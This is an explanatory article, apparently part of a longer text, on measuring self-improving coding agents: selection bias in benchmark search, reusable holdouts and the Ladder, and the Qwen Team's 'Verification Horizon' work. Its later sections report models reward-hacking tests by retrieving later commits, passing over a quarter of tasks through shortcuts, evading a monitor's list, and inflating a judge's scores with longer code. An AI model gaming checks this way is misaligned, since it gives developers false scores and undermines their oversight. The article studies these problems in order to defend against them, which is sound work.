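Hu and Tang measured the effect by having Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classifying questions and solving maths problems. By the end of a search, the score on the selection set was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy when the set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256. Most rewrites after the first were harmful, and only 4% to 39% improved on the version they replaced, depending on the setting. When good changes are this rare, a larger share of the changes that raise the score do so by luck.

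#### Testing the winner on fresh tasks

A fresh test removes the bias because luck on the old tasks has no effect on the new ones. In the example with 20 equal versions, the winner's expected score on 60 new tasks is 50%. The team should run the starting agent on the same new tasks and report the difference. Hu and Tang found that testing on 64 unused items removed the average bias from reported gains, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. The new tasks stop being fresh if the team dislikes the result, makes another version and tests it on them, because the team is then selecting on those tasks too.

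Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, kept these jobs apart. On HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems, they used 16 problems to learn which code changes looked promising, 48 to choose among versions and the remaining 100 only to measure the result. Across twelve searches with GPT-4o, their method raised the score on those 100 problems from 81.2% to 87.0% on average. When they instead took whichever of 96 changes did best on the first 16 problems, the score on the 100 was 82.8%, less than two points above where it started.

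Fresh tests give an unbiased estimate of the gain, but they may not help a search find a better agent. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting changes, and none did better over whole runs than keeping whichever version scored higher. They suggest that a lucky high score may itself act as a stricter rule, since later versions have to beat it. This blocks harmful changes, but also some good ones. For example, if a version with a true success rate of 50% has scored 62%, a challenger with a true rate of 55% and its own sample of 60 tasks will beat that score only about one time in eight.

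### Using one held-out set many times

Few teams have enough old pull requests to make a new test set after every change, so they reuse the same held-out tasks. Each score gives them a little information about those tasks, which they can use in the next version of the agent. After enough rounds, the held-out set has become a selection set, even if nobody has read the tasks.

The reusable holdout (Dwork et al., 2015) limits how much each evaluation reveals about the held-out tasks. The harness scores every version on both an open set and the held-out set. It reports only the open-set score unless the two differ by more than a threshold, in which case it reports the held-out score with random noise added. It can report held-out scores only a fixed number of times before the team needs new tasks.

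Also in 2015, Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions. It publishes a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Someone who submits hundreds of nearly identical versions therefore learns nothing from small changes in score, and the error in the published best score grows very slowly with the number of submissions.

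Both methods suit large test sets better than small ones. With 60 tasks and a true rate near 50%, a margin of one standard error is about four tasks, so a real gain of two tasks would usually go unreported. A small team may do better to hide the held-out scores and look at them only once or twice a year. In AIDE², by contrast, the agent that proposes rewrites sees every private score, including those of rejected versions. Its four outside benchmarks are useful partly because none of the scores the agent sees come from them.

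### Luck and exploitation need different tests

Testing an agent on new tasks shows whether its high score was luck, but not whether it has learned to exploit the check. If a version of the agent has found that its test environments contain the later commits, and the team builds the new tasks the same way, it will copy those fixes too. Its score will stay high without measuring how well it can write fixes itself.

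The formula for wrong verdicts shows the same thing. Suppose half of an agent's patches are correct, and the tests pass 90% of correct patches and 10% of wrong ones. The agent scores 50%. If a change to the agent causes the tests to pass 30% of its wrong patches, the score rises to 60% while half of the patches are still wrong. Neither a larger test set nor the Ladder would reveal this, because the 60% accurately measures how often the agent's patches pass.

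To find exploitation, the team has to change the check by sealing the environment, running stronger tests or having people read some of the passing patches. In a similar check, Srikanth and colleagues took small graphics-processor programs that agents had tried to make fast in an isolated speed test, and put them into real training runs to see whether the gains remained. The starting agent's gains failed this second test in 55% of 38 cases, and the final agent's in 32%. The difference is only about nine cases, but it is some evidence that selecting agents by score does not always make them exploit the score more.

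### The Verification Horizon

Exploitation matters most when developers use the check to train the model itself, because training can reward a successful shortcut thousands of times. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team describes three qualities that a check needs for this purpose. It should be *scalable*, meaning practical to run on a huge number of attempts; *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what the user wanted; and *robust*, meaning that its results stay accurate when a model is learning to satisfy it.

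According to the Qwen Team, most checks have only two of three qualities: scalability, faithfulness to what users want, and robustness. Tests are scalable and fairly robust, but they cover only a small part of what users want. A language model can judge more of what users want at scale, but it is easier to fool. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them to judge every attempt.

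The team's main experiment trained a Qwen model on tasks made from pull requests, with hidden tests as the reward. The researchers had already removed later commits from the repositories and switched off the network for tasks that did not need it. The model still retrieved some form of the finished solution in 4.3% of training runs. It passed 72% of those runs, compared with 60% of all runs, so training on the test results alone would tend to encourage retrieval.

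The researchers added a monitor that checked each run's commands, network use and edits for signs of a shortcut, and reduced the reward when it found one. Periodically, a reviewing agent looked through recent runs for new tricks, and the researchers added the recurring ones to the monitor's list. The table shows the averages on SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro.

| Share of all tasks | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
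|---|---|---|
| Passed with a shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed without a shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate, the sum of the other two rows, fell by almost 8 points. A team choosing between the two models by ordinary test scores would have picked the one that used shortcuts on over a quarter of the tasks. The same is true on each of the three benchmarks.

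#### How much of the 20-point gain is skill?

The rise from 40% to 61% may overstate the improvement. A pass counts as clean if the monitor finds no shortcut, and the researchers had trained the second model to avoid the shortcuts the monitor detects. Some of that model's clean passes may use shortcuts that weren't on the monitor's list.

The unmonitored model could probably have solved many of the tasks on which it took a shortcut. In Cursor's test, Claude Opus 4.8 Max could solve roughly 74% of such tasks without access to the fix. If the same were true of the unmonitored Qwen model, about 21 of its 28.6 points of shortcut passes would have been passes anyway, and its real success rate would be about 61%, the same as the monitored model's. A weaker model could solve far fewer of these tasks without the fix, however. The unmonitored model's clean rate also fell sharply late in training,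 which could mean either that it was losing skill or that it was using shortcuts on tasks it could still solve.

Running both models in a sealed environment would distinguish between the two explanations. The experiment so far is good evidence that the monitor changed how the model worked, but weaker evidence that it made the model a better programmer.

### Does every fixed check eventually fail?

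The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, so developers must keep improving the check along with the agent. A check can stop being effective in two ways, and the evidence for one is much stronger.

A fixed set of tasks will almost certainly become too easy, even if nobody exploits the benchmark. When Claude Opus 5 resolved all but four of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, the benchmark could no longer show whether a newer agent was better.

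Agents may not always learn to exploit a fixed check. In the Qwen Team's web design experiment, one fixed judge scored pages from their code and screenshots, and the model in training learned to raise its scores by writing longer and longer code. Another fixed judge, which clicked through the finished page, did not have this problem during the experiment. The coding experiment compared an updated monitor with no monitor, so it doesn't show how well a monitor with a fixed list would have worked. AIDE² also kept the same tasks and the same rule for accepting rewrites throughout its search, apart from the repair to one scoring script, and the rate of false speed gains fell.

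The Qwen Team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves as intended. A team doesn't need a perfect check, because it can reject any patch it can't verify. It would lose some good patches this way, but it wouldn't have to accept bad ones. Specifying the intended behaviour is harder. Someone has to do this before a patch can be verified, and for most changes to a repository nobody has done it completely.

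The claim is therefore too strong as a universal rule, but the practical advice is sound. People measure a check's error rates on a particular set of patches, and those rates may not hold for an agent that has learned over thousands of attempts what passes the check. Teams should remeasure them whenever the agent changes substantially.

Scores from before and after an update to the check are not comparable, so a team can run the old and new checks side by side for a while and rerun an old agent under the new one. It can also have people read a small random sample of passing patches from every version, and keep their verdicts out of training and selection. The sample may be too small to rank two similar agents, but a growing share of wrong patches in it would be a warning that the score is rising for the wrong reason.
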